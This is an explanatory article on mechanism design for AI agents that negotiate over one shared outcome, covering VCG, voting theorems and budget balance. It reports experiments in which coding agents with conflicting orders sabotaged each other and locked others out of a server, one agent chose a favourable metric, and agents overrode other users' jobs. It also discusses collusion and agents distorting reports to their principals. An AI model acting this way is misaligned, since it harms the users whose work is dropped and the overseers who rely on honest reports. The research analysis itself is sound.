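# Mechanism Design for AI Agents That Bid or Negotiate over a Single Outcome

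## Agents, principals and the single outcome they must settle

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write the rules of a collective decision when each participant privately knows something that the decision depends on and may gain by misstating it. Most of game theory works out how people will behave under given rules, whereas mechanism design looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce a desired result. The field goes back to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published from 1960 on, and he shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Its traditional subjects are auctions, elections and public works. Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that AI systems have been involved since 2023, both as participants and as designers.

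An AI agent that bids or negotiates usually does so for a person, company or group, called its principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. Much of the economics literature, including Novikov's survey, instead uses "principal" for whoever writes the rules.

In a hypothetical example, three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, share a warehouse that runs by day, and their agents must decide whether to move it to a night shift. Alder would gain $50,000 a year from the move, Birch would lose $20,000 and Cedar would lose $10,000. These amounts are the companies' valuations of the night shift relative to the day shift, and each company knows only its own. The shift the agents choose is the outcome, and it binds all three companies. The disagreement point is the day shift, which stays in place if the agents fail to agree.

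If the three had been dividing up storage bays, each would have cared mainly about its own, and they could have settled a dispute by each taking a few less. A night shift can't be divided that way, so Birch gets the same shift as Alder even though Birch hates it. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain that a person who benefits from a public project would pay up to the full benefit to have it go ahead, and a person it hurts would pay up to the full harm to stop it. Both kinds of problem fit the same formal framework, and Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* treats even an auction as a "single joint decision" about who wins. But the incentives to misreport differ. When an outcome serves everyone, a party has reason to understate its interest in the hope that the others will pay. Paul Samuelson pointed this out in 1954, in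 a passage about "false signals" that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) quoted in its background paper for the 2007 prize. He concluded that no mechanism could secure an efficient level of public goods, a conjecture that mechanism design made it possible to check precisely.

### What a mechanism consists of

A mechanism has three parts. Each agent i has a message set Mᵢ, the list of things it may say: a number, a vote, a whole schedule of values. An outcome rule g turns the messages of all the agents into one outcome x. A payment rule p fixes what each party pays, with a negative payment meaning that the party receives money. A party's utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment:

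uᵢ = vᵢ(x) − pᵢ

Parkes (2008) points out in *Computational Mechanism Design* that this simple formula leaves out budget limits and risk aversion. The basic model also assumes that each party's value depends only on its own information. This assumption fails if, for instance, Cedar would value the night shift differently after learning why Birch dreads it.

In one possible mechanism for the warehouse, each agent reports a gain or a loss from the night shift. If the reported gain exceeds the total reported losses, the warehouse moves, and Alder pays the other two whatever losses they reported. Otherwise nothing changes and nobody pays. With honest reports, the net gain is 50 − 20 − 10 = 20, so the warehouse moves. Alder pays 30 and comes out 20 ahead, while Birch and Cedar break even.

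Four properties describe how good such a mechanism is.

- An outcome is efficient if it gives the highest total value to all parties: the night shift, worth 20 in total against 0 for the day shift.
- A mechanism is individually rational if no party ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. The compensation rule passes for any company that reports honestly; a bare order to work nights would cost Birch 20.
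- It is budget-balanced if the payments among the parties sum to zero, as they do when Alder's 30 goes to Birch and Cedar. A looser version in the literature allows money to leave the group but never to come in from outside.
- It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is an example, because voting for the shift one dislikes can only help that shift to win.

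The compensation rule fails the last test. If Birch's agent reports a loss of 35, the sum is still positive (50 − 35 − 10 = 5), the warehouse still moves, and Birch receives 35 for a real loss of 20. If Cedar's agent reasons the same way and reports 25, the reported losses total 60, the warehouse stays on days, and the companies lose the 20 they could have shared. Under the majority vote, nobody has a reason to lie, but Birch and Cedar outvote Alder, and the same 20 is lost.

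In symbols, write v₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except i. A mechanism that collects valuations is strategyproof if, for every agent i, every true valuation vᵢ, every false one v′ᵢ and every v₋ᵢ,

vᵢ(g(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(g(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ).

The best-known example with money is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. If the rival bid is 7, the bidder pays 7 with any winning bid, so bidding less than 10 saves nothing and could lose them the item. If the rival bid is 12, they can win only by paying 12 for something worth 10 to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the idea to shared choices like the warehouse shift.

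Designers sometimes use a weaker standard, Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility. It requires truthful reporting to be an agent's best choice only on average, and only if the other agents are truthful too. The parties must also hold common beliefs about which valuations are likely. This standard allows the expected externality mechanism, which Parkes describes as efficient and exactly budget-balanced. However, the mechanism is individually rational only in a limited sense. Before a party learns its own valuation, it expects to do no worse by joining, but it may well regret joining afterwards. Parkes calls this a critical weakness in many settings.

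The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI agent to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent find another, delegate tasks to it and negotiate with it. Both protocols standardise how messages travel, but Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that neither ensures that the result is efficient or safe from lying.

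### The revelation principle

Mechanisms can take an enormous number of forms, such as rounds of offers, rising prices or votes with vetoes. The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, narrows the search. If any mechanism achieves some result when agents play their best strategies, then a mechanism that only collects valuations, and in which honesty is a best strategy, achieves the same result with the same payments.

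To prove this, suppose that in the original mechanism an agent with valuation vᵢ does best to send the message sᵢ(vᵢ), whatever the others do. A new mechanism can collect the valuations, compute sᵢ(vᵢ) for each agent, and apply the original outcome and payment rules to those messages. An agent that reports v′ᵢ instead of vᵢ only replaces the message sᵢ(vᵢ) with sᵢ(v′ᵢ). Since sᵢ(vᵢ) was already its best message, the agent cannot gain by misreporting.

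The same argument works for the weaker standard. In a first-price auction, for example, the winner pays its own bid. If there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) each bids half its value. If a clerk instead asks the bidders for their values and enters half of each as the bid, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The auction with the clerk is still not strategyproof. If one bidder is known to report 0.2 regardless of its value, a rival with a value of 0.8 does better to report slightly more than 0.2 and pay a little over 0.1, since an honest report would make it pay 0.4.

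The principle is mostly useful for ruling things out. If no honest mechanism has a certain set of properties, no mechanism does. The principle is much less useful for designing mechanisms. It guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but as Novikov notes, there may be other equilibria, and agents might reach one of those instead.

The principle also assumes that agents can work out their valuations and report them in a message. A contract with 20 clauses, each either in or out, has more than a million versions, and no company has priced them all. Parkes stresses that the principle does not account for this work, and that step-by-step procedures, such as rising-price auctions, can often run on far less information from each participant. The clerk must also know the equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) lists this as one of four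 unstated requirements of the construction, along with knowledge of the likely valuations and payoffs, a party that everybody trusts to run the procedure, and a channel wide enough to carry a full valuation.

Dube suggests that AI agents supply much of this in practice. An agent learns from experience how to play, and a few sentences from its principal replace the full valuation. But the agent then takes the clerk's place, and its goals may differ from its principal's. So the old assurance that honesty is in one's interest no longer applies to conversation between the two.

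### Who is lying to whom

When Birch's agent reports a loss of 35, outsiders cannot tell where the figure came from. It has three possible sources, and each calls for a different remedy.

Birch may have lied to its own agent, and Dube works out when such a lie benefits the principal. The most a principal can gain by lying is the difference between the best result that any briefing could lead the agent to achieve and the result it achieves after an honest one. Consider an agent that always bids exactly the value its principal gives it, in a first-price auction against a rival bid that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. A principal whose true value is 200 earns nothing by reporting it, because the agent pays 200 whenever it wins. If the principal claims a value of 100 instead, it wins a third of the time with a profit of 100, or about 33 on average. In a second-price auction,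 the principal would have no reason to lie to the same agent. A principal has nothing to gain by lying exactly when its agent is loyal, meaning that the agent already picks the best action for its principal among those it can be steered to take.

Dube makes only modest claims for the identity itself, which generalises an earlier finding by Kolumbus and Nisan about principals who delegate to learning agents. With those agents, it is the first-price auction that rewards honesty, so the auction format alone does not determine whether honesty is rewarded. The identity also reveals little about an agent's quality, since an agent that ignores its briefing and always does the same thing gives no one a reason to lie to it but is useless.

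The second possibility is that Birch told its agent the truth and the agent lied on Birch's behalf. Classical theory addresses this case, treating the agent and its principal as one player. Under the compensation rule, a loyal and competent agent will exaggerate because exaggerating serves Birch. Loyalty removes the principal's reason to lie to its agent, but only a change of rules, ideally to strategyproof ones, removes the agent's reason to lie.

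The agent may also have misunderstood Birch's interests or be pursuing something else. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy, with 30 trials for each of two language models. One model bid its exact valuation every time. The other came close but was exactly truthful in only 3.3% of trials, although it had nothing to gain by bidding differently. The item still went to the right bidder in every trial, so the errors did not reduce efficiency there, and 30 trials is a small sample. Still, a proof that bidders cannot gain by lying applies to rational players, and a given model may not behave like one.

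Deliberate disloyalty is harder to deal with. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an agent will rationally withhold or distort information if its goals diverge from its principal's, it knows things the principal cannot see, and it knows it is being overseen. The claim is theoretical, but it marks a limit of auction-style remedies, because payments that make honesty profitable for Birch do not motivate an agent that does not care about Birch's profits.

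The three can also combine. Suppose Birch, hoping for more compensation, tells its agent that the loss is 30, and the agent adds a bargaining margin of 15 and reports 45. With Cedar's honest 10, the reported losses reach 55, more than Alder's 50, so the warehouse stays on days and Birch gets no compensation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

False reports are one way a group of agents can fail. Hammond and colleagues classify failures more broadly, by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

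Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions to achieve it. In an experiment for their report, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Although the two copies shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other.

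They do not expect the same of conflict, their term for agents with different goals failing to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them. More precisely, conflict is any result that could be improved for one party without harming another. The warehouse stuck on days after two inflated claims is an example, because any total compensation between 30 and 50, suitably divided, would have left all three companies better off. Bargaining theory addresses how they should choose a figure in that range. Each agent did its best for its own principal, so aligning every agent with its principal is not enough to prevent conflict, and more capable agents may even make it worse.

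Collusion is cooperation that nobody else wants, usually secret and harmful to a third party. Under the compensation rule, the agents of Birch and Cedar could agree to report losses of 30 and 19. The total of 49 is just under Alder's 50, so the warehouse moves and Alder keeps only 1, instead of the 20 it would have kept if they had reported honestly. Making the rule strategyproof would not necessarily prevent this, because strategyproofness covers only an agent that lies alone. Parkes makes the same reservation about the term. Some methods of keeping AI systems safe also rely on one model to check or attack another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the models learn to cooperate unnoticed.

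## Three coding agents with incompatible orders and one server

Agents that encounter each other on a shared computer system may have no rule to work under, unlike the agents in the warehouse example, who had one even though it rewarded exaggeration. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic staged such an encounter, along with tests of price-fixing and of lying sources.

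In each run, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model their own virtual machines. A fourth machine held the backend of an application, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. One copy had orders to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and did 120 runs with each of six models.

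Only one version of the backend could end up in service, so the agents faced a choice of a single outcome, but they had no set way to make it. Unlike the warehouse companies, none of which can start a night shift alone, each agent could install its own version at any time, and the other two could replace it a minute later. The disagreement point, meaning what would happen if they reached no agreement, was therefore a fight over the server. One agent, a copy of the model Mythos Preview, considered shutting the others out. It weighed the concern that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" against the risk of an "infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable", where "prod" is the live server.

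### How the runs ended

Agents of every model soon came to see the others' work as deliberate obstruction, and they sabotaged one another more and more aggressively while protecting their own changes. Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome: force if one agent took away the others' access, passivity if all but one gave up, and truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Some runs never settled.

Truces ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5. The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*. Those two also left dozens of runs unresolved after four hours, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly finished within two hours.

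However, more capable models were not always more cooperative. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed the lock-out and agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces because the categories reflect only how a run ended, but on a working system the lock-out could already have done damage. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate traits, and that a more skilled model may resort to force sooner.

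Some of the fighting happened because agents wrongly assumed the others were hostile. They tended to reach a truce once they realised that the others were following conflicting orders. Better communication could clear up that misunderstanding, but the orders would still be incompatible.

The 98% figure doesn't show how often agents would make peace in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that both conditions rarely hold in normal use. Anthropic says the test was inspired by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but gives no details of the case. Every run also used three copies of the same model. If a Mythos 5 agent offered a truce to two agents from other companies, one of them might keep fighting,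 and a truce needs everyone's agreement.

### A contest the agents arranged themselves

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament. They tested how well the application performed in each language, and the losers gave way to the winner. In mechanism design terms, each agent's message was a working program, the outcome rule picked the program with the best score, and there were no payments. This contest has an advantage over the compensation rule for the warehouse, under which Birch can claim any loss it likes, because a program's measured speed doesn't depend on what its agent claims.

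The manipulation came earlier, when the agents chose the test. In one episode, the Rust agent decided to propose an objective criterion that everyone could check, and noted that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means picking a measure because of who wins on it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost, and handed over the codebase.

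Choosing a test can amount to choosing the winner. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agents could compare the programs on speed, on the time it takes to build them, or on how many of the company's engineers can maintain them. Suppose also that everyone knows Rust would win on speed, Go on build time and TypeScript on maintenance. If w(t) is the language that wins test t, then agent i's value for holding test t is

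vᵢ(w(t)),

which is just its value for the winning language. A vote on the tests would split three ways, exactly as a vote on the languages would. The agents could look for a rule for choosing the test, but they would disagree about that rule for the same reason.

Uncertainty about who will win makes it easier for the agents to agree on a mechanism, but it also lets a better-informed agent choose one that favors it. Suppose each agent gets 1 if its language wins and 0 otherwise, and endless fighting gives everyone 0. If the Go agent believes that each language is equally likely to win a speed test, it expects 1/3 and accepts the test. If the Rust agent knows that Rust wins such tests nine times out of ten, it expects 0.9, which leaves the other two an average of 0.05 each. The Rust agent has gained at their expense without stating anything false. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because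 the Rust agent's advantage came from choosing the mechanism.

The other agents may not have been fooled, since they were copies of the same model and presumably knew as much about Rust's speed as the Rust agent did. In the example, even a 5% chance is better than a fight that gives them nothing, so they could have accepted the test knowing it was unfavourable. The Rust agent's advantage would then have come from making the first acceptable offer while the alternative was bad for everyone. Either explanation fits what Anthropic reports.

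A person with no stake in the result could choose the test instead, or the company could set it before anyone knows which agent will argue for which language. Picking a language at random would also prevent metric shopping, but it would ignore how well each language suits the job.

### What the users lost

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls the contest a successful truce and a failed delegation, because two of the three users' requests disappeared. That is slightly unfair to the agents, since the requests were incompatible and at least two had to fail under any settlement on one server. The problem is that the users had no say in which requests failed or in what the contest should measure.

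The agents also lacked the information to choose well for their users. An order to move a backend to Go doesn't reveal how much Go is worth to the person who gave it. If that person's whole team works only in Go, the language might be worth $50,000 to them, while the Rust user might value a slightly faster program at $5,000. Rust would still win a speed test. The Go user might even prefer staying with Python to moving to Rust. In that case the contest would leave them worse off than if nobody had touched the server, so their agent's consent would not make it individually rational for them.

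A group decision can also leave out one person's wishes when the agents aren't fighting. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in several simulated workplaces and everyday settings. In one setting, a group of 4 to 16 people needed a single food order or lodging booking, and one of them had made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent serving the whole group honoured that request about twice as often as a team of the members' separate agents did. The teams did better when the platform made an agent read the other agents' messages before it could commit the group to an order.

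### Whether to settle or to ask

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, wrote down what the conflict was about and asked a human to step in, rather than holding a tournament. This seems the better course when orders clash, because the users can say how much they care about each language, and somebody at the company presumably has the authority to decide. Asking also takes little time compared with hours of rival programming, and it lets an agent stop fighting without giving away something that belongs to its user.

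The commentary goes further, arguing that the surrounding system, rather than the agents, should halt work when orders conflict, because some agents attacked first and apologised later. It also argues that users should make the final decision on whether a task is complete. A supervisor with real control could have prevented the dispute by choosing one language before work began, but the title alone is not enough. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game and named one of them chief executive, the results hardly changed, which the commentary attributes to the chief executive's inability to cancel work or control a budget.

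Agents can also hand off cases they should resolve themselves. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic in which each caller's agent had to fit in an urgent patient by moving a routine patient to another time. Agents running on Sonnet 5 often offered a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead. The researchers then told the agents not to pass urgent patients on, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. The share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one rose from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 and from 71% to 95% for Opus 5. Unlike the server agents, these agents only had to apply the clinic's existing decision that urgent patients came first.

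It is hard to train agents to get this right every time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes why. Developers want an agent to stick to its task when a group of agents goes astray, but an agent that sticks to it too firmly may take extreme action or resist human correction. An agent that readily gives up its task for a group's goal avoids those fights, but other agents can more easily draw it into collusion. The Go and TypeScript agents ended a conflict by conceding, but the same readiness to concede would be dangerous in a group with a harmful plan.

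### A queue with room for only a few jobs

Anthropic found a similar problem when it had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that automatically requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The single outcome here is the order in which the system takes the jobs. An agent improves its chance of getting the next slot by asking more often, whatever the others do, but if all the agents ask more often, none gains an advantage and the system is overloaded. Requests also carry no information about how much a job matters, so the 117 accepted jobs may not have been the important ones. The figures come from one run, which shows that such a system can fail this badly but isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

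Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, though it adds that this depends on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. The commentary argues that hard limits on requests would be better. A limit would stop the flood of requests, but the system would still need a way to decide which jobs go first.

Paliskara and colleagues tested how much communication helps with that decision. Agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible.

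| Model | Separate agents, no messages | Separate agents with messages | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped a lot, but separate agents still achieved less than half of what a single agent did. In larger teams, many agents never acted at all. Some models used force here too. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. An agent can therefore raise the group's total by overriding other people's jobs, so the total is a poor measure of how fairly each user was treated.

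A clear order of priority closed the gap between separate agents and a single agent in a related test. Four users wanted their code changes merged before a release deadline, and there was not enough time for all of them. Separate agents achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. Both models reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a team leader dropped the last change from the list, although each scenario was run only five times. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the priorities, so a person could set the order once and leave the agents to carry it out.

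In the computing-budget test, too, a leader told to rank jobs by value improved the results. But the researchers had written the users' descriptions of their jobs. Real users who knew that a leader ranked jobs by stated importance would have an incentive to call their own jobs urgent.

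## Paying for influence over a shared choice: the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The three coding agents could have voted on the language instead of fighting over the server. Suppose their users value each language as follows, in thousands of dollars.

| | Rust | TypeScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust agent's user | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| TypeScript agent's user | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Go agent's user | 0 | 10 | 35 |
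| Total | 60 | 60 | 85 |

Go is the efficient choice, with a total of 85. Each agent has one vote, and ties go to Rust. If all three vote for their favourites, each language gets one vote, so Rust wins and the TypeScript user gets nothing. If the TypeScript agent votes for Go instead, Go wins and its user gets 30.

The Go agent has the same incentive to switch, because a vote for TypeScript would get its user 10 instead of 0. But if both agents switch at once, the vote is again a three-way tie and Rust wins again. The best vote depends on how the others vote, so each agent has a reason to predict the others and to mislead them.

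### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem. Their theorem covers every rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking, and no single voter always gets their way. No such rule is strategyproof, so in some situations a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

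Replacing rankings with scores doesn't help either, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers other kinds of ballot. If the agents scored each language and the highest total won, the Rust agent could claim 90 for Rust and win without paying anything.

Relaxing one of the conditions can make honesty safe, but each way has a drawback. Majority vote was strategyproof for the warehouse decision because it had only two options. A lottery that picks one agent and adopts its favourite is also strategyproof, but its average total in the language example is about 68 instead of 85.

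A known pattern in the voters' preferences can also help. When options lie along a line, as meeting times do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. The three users happen to fit this pattern if the languages are ordered Rust, Go, TypeScript, and the median is Go. But programming languages have no natural order, and the agents couldn't count on the pattern in advance. The median also doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels, so it would still be Go if Rust were worth 600 to the Rust user.

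The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not whether AI agents would find them. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. In each election, a program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether lying would help and which lie is best. They have published the design but no scores for language models. The nearest evidence they cite is a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. Manipulation was comparatively easy for the networks under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, and comparatively hard under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular option each round.

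Payments relax the condition that voters may rank outcomes in any order, because an outcome now includes a bill for each user as well as a language. Users may still rank the languages in any order, but they would all rather pay 10 for Rust than 20. A mechanism can use that shared preference to make lying unprofitable.

### How VCG sets the payments

William Vickrey published the second-price auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended its logic to shared choices in the early 1970s. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports a value for every possible outcome, and the chosen outcome is the one with the highest total. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

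Write R₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that all agents except i report for outcome x, and x* for the winning outcome. Agent i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x) − R₋ᵢ(x*).

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could have had if agent i had not taken part, and the second is the total value they get when it does. If everyone reports honestly, Go wins with a total value of 85, and the payments are as follows:

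| Agent left out | Others' total for Rust | Others' total for TypeScript | Others' total for Go | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust agent | 0 | 60 | 65 | 65 − 65 = 0 |
| TypeScript agent | 60 | 10 | 55 | 60 − 55 = 5 |
| Go agent | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 − 50 = 10 |

The Rust agent pays nothing because Go would have won without it. Rust would have won if either of the other two agents had been absent, so each of them pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value the others get from the choice. After payments, the Rust user is 20 ahead and the other two users are 25 ahead.

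The Rust agent could still force a win for Rust by claiming that Rust is worth 90. Without the Rust agent, the other two would have had 65, and they get nothing from Rust, so the Rust agent pays 65 for a language worth 60 to its user. The user ends up 5 behind, whereas an honest report would have put them 20 ahead. The Go agent can't get Go for less by understating its value, because it pays 10 for any report above 10, and Go loses if it reports less.

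The proof that honesty is always best is short. An agent's utility is its true value for the winning outcome minus its payment, or

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + R₋ᵢ(x*) − maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x).

The last term depends only on the other agents' reports, so agent i cannot change it. Agent i can affect only the sum of the first two terms, which is its true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the outcome that maximises agent i's reported value plus the others' reported values. If agent i reports its true values, these two sums are the same, so the mechanism picks the best outcome for agent i and no false report can do better. For the Rust agent, the formula gives 85 − 65 = 20 if Go wins and 60 − 65 = −5 if either of the other languages wins.

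The proof holds even if other agents lie and no one knows which valuations are likely, but it assumes that each agent acts alone and under one name. Agents that collude or use false names can defeat VCG.

### The money that has to leave

The operator can't simply refund any of the 15 that the agents pay, because a refund is only safe if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Suppose the operator split the 15 equally, so that each user got 5 back. The Rust agent could then raise its claim for Rust to 80. Go would still win, but the TypeScript agent's payment would rise from 5 to 25 and the Go agent's from 10 to 30. Each refund would grow to about 18, so the Rust user would gain about 13 from the lie.

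Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the late 1970s that safe refunds can't solve the problem in general. If agents may have any valuations, then every efficient and strategyproof mechanism has payments of the form

pᵢ = hᵢ − R₋ᵢ(x*),

where hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. VCG is the version in which hᵢ is the most the others could have had.

An example with two companies deciding whether to make a change shows why such payments can't always balance. Let W be the total value of the better choice, counting no change as 0. The two payments add up to h₁ + h₂ − W, so a balanced budget requires W = h₁ + h₂ in every case. Suppose each company either gains 1 or loses 1 from the change. If both gain, W is 2. If both lose, or if one gains and the other loses, W is 0. W therefore sums to 2 over the two cases where the companies both gain or both lose,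 and to 0 over the two mixed cases. But h₁ + h₂ must have the same sum over both pairs of cases, because each h depends only on the other company's report, and each company reports one gain and one loss in each pair. So no choice of h₁ and h₂ balances the budget in all four cases.

The problem is worse when the outcome can hurt someone. In the warehouse example, Alder gains 50 from the night shift while Birch loses 20 and Cedar loses 10. Under VCG, the warehouse moves to the night shift and Alder pays 30, but Birch and Cedar receive none of that money. Both are worse off than under the day shift, so VCG isn't individually rational here. VCG is individually rational when every party values every outcome at zero or more, as in the language example.

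The compensation rule gave Alder's 30 to Birch and Cedar in a way that rewarded them for exaggerating their losses. To compensate them without rewarding exaggeration, the mechanism would have to pay each of them the largest loss it could have claimed without stopping the move, which is 40 for Birch and 30 for Cedar. These payments total 70, but Alder still pays only 30, so somebody outside the group would have to contribute 40 to a decision worth 20.

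If the three companies belong to one parent, or the coding agents' users work for one employer, the payments can go to the central budget. Independent companies have a harder time, because whoever runs the mechanism and keeps the payments gains from larger ones. The agents have to trust that operator not to invent reports that raise their payments.

### Balancing the budget with averages

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance exactly if the designer accepts a weaker guarantee of honesty. In their expected externality mechanism, the efficient outcome still wins, but the payments depend on what an agent's report does to the others on average. Let ξᵢ be the total value that the others can expect to get, given agent i's report and the shared beliefs about their valuations. With n agents, agent i receives ξᵢ and pays an equal share of what every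 other agent receives:

pᵢ = (sum of all the other agents' ξ) / (n − 1) − ξᵢ.

The other agents pay whatever each agent receives, so the payments sum to zero. Honesty is best on average for the same reason as in VCG. The agent gets its own value plus the expected value to everyone else, and it cannot influence what it pays towards the amounts the others receive.

Two companies are each equally likely to gain 30 or lose 20 from a night shift, independently of one another. The shift goes ahead unless both would lose. If a company reports a gain, the shift is certain, and the other company's expected gain is (30 − 20) / 2 = 5. If it reports a loss, the shift happens only if the other company gains 30, which is half the time, so the other's expected gain is 15. When one company gains and the other loses, the loser therefore receives 15 and pays 5, which means the winner pays it a net 10 and no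 money leaves the pair.

But the loser is still 10 worse off than without the shift. Before the companies learn their own valuations, each expects to gain 10 from taking part. Once a company learns that it is in the losing position, it expects to lose 5 and would rather stay out. Parkes considers this weakness critical. The mechanism works best if the parties sign up before they know how a particular decision will affect them, as companies might when they agree on rules for many future decisions.

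The mechanism also relies on participants not knowing too much about each other. Suppose one company discovers that both gain from the shift. An honest report leaves it with 30, because it receives 5 and pays 5. If it reports a loss, the shift still goes ahead, but the company receives 15 and pays 5, leaving it with 40. Under VCG, it would have no reason to lie, whatever it had discovered. AI agents may often have this kind of knowledge if they can research each other before a decision, or if they run on the same model and can guess how a counterpart reasons.

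### Finding the exact optimum

The proof that agents do best by reporting honestly under VCG relies on the mechanism finding the outcome with the highest total reported value. This is easy with three languages to compare, but a joint plan may have millions of versions, and for many such problems no known method is always fast. If the mechanism uses an approximate answer instead, an agent may profit by lying.

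For example, suppose the search saves time by skipping Go unless some agent values it at 40 or more. With honest reports, the search skips Go, Rust wins its tie with TypeScript, and the Go agent's user gets nothing. If the Go agent reports 40 for Go instead of 35, the search includes Go, which wins with a total of 90. The agent pays 10 for a language worth 35 to its user. The lie also helps the group here, but agents would now have to study the search procedure to know what to report, which a strategyproof mechanism is meant to make unnecessary.

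*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design (2026)*, which applies VCG to supply-chain planning, notes that calculating each agent's payment requires solving the whole planning problem again without that agent. Ten agents therefore need up to eleven searches, including the original one. The paper does make reporting easier by letting each agent submit a program that computes its best responses during the planning procedure, instead of a value for every possible plan.

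A designer can also restrict VCG to problems that a simple method solves exactly. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum (2026)*, agents compete for computing services, and code first checks whether the available capacity has a particular mathematical structure. If it does, and each agent wants only one unit, serving the most valuable requests first gives the exact optimum, so VCG's conditions hold. In simulations with 10 random seeds and 30 rounds, one agent at a time scaled its reported valuations up or down while the others stayed honest. Every misreport left the agent worse off on average. The simulations are a useful check that the code implements the theory correctly, but they only cover agents that lie alone and scale all their values by the same factor.

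### Whose money counts

VCG measures how much an outcome matters to a party by how much the party would pay for it. If the Rust user were a large company willing to pay 600 for Rust, Rust would win and the company would pay 65. The other two users would get a language they can't use and none of the money. This choice is efficient in the technical sense, but the 600 may reflect the company's wealth more than its need.

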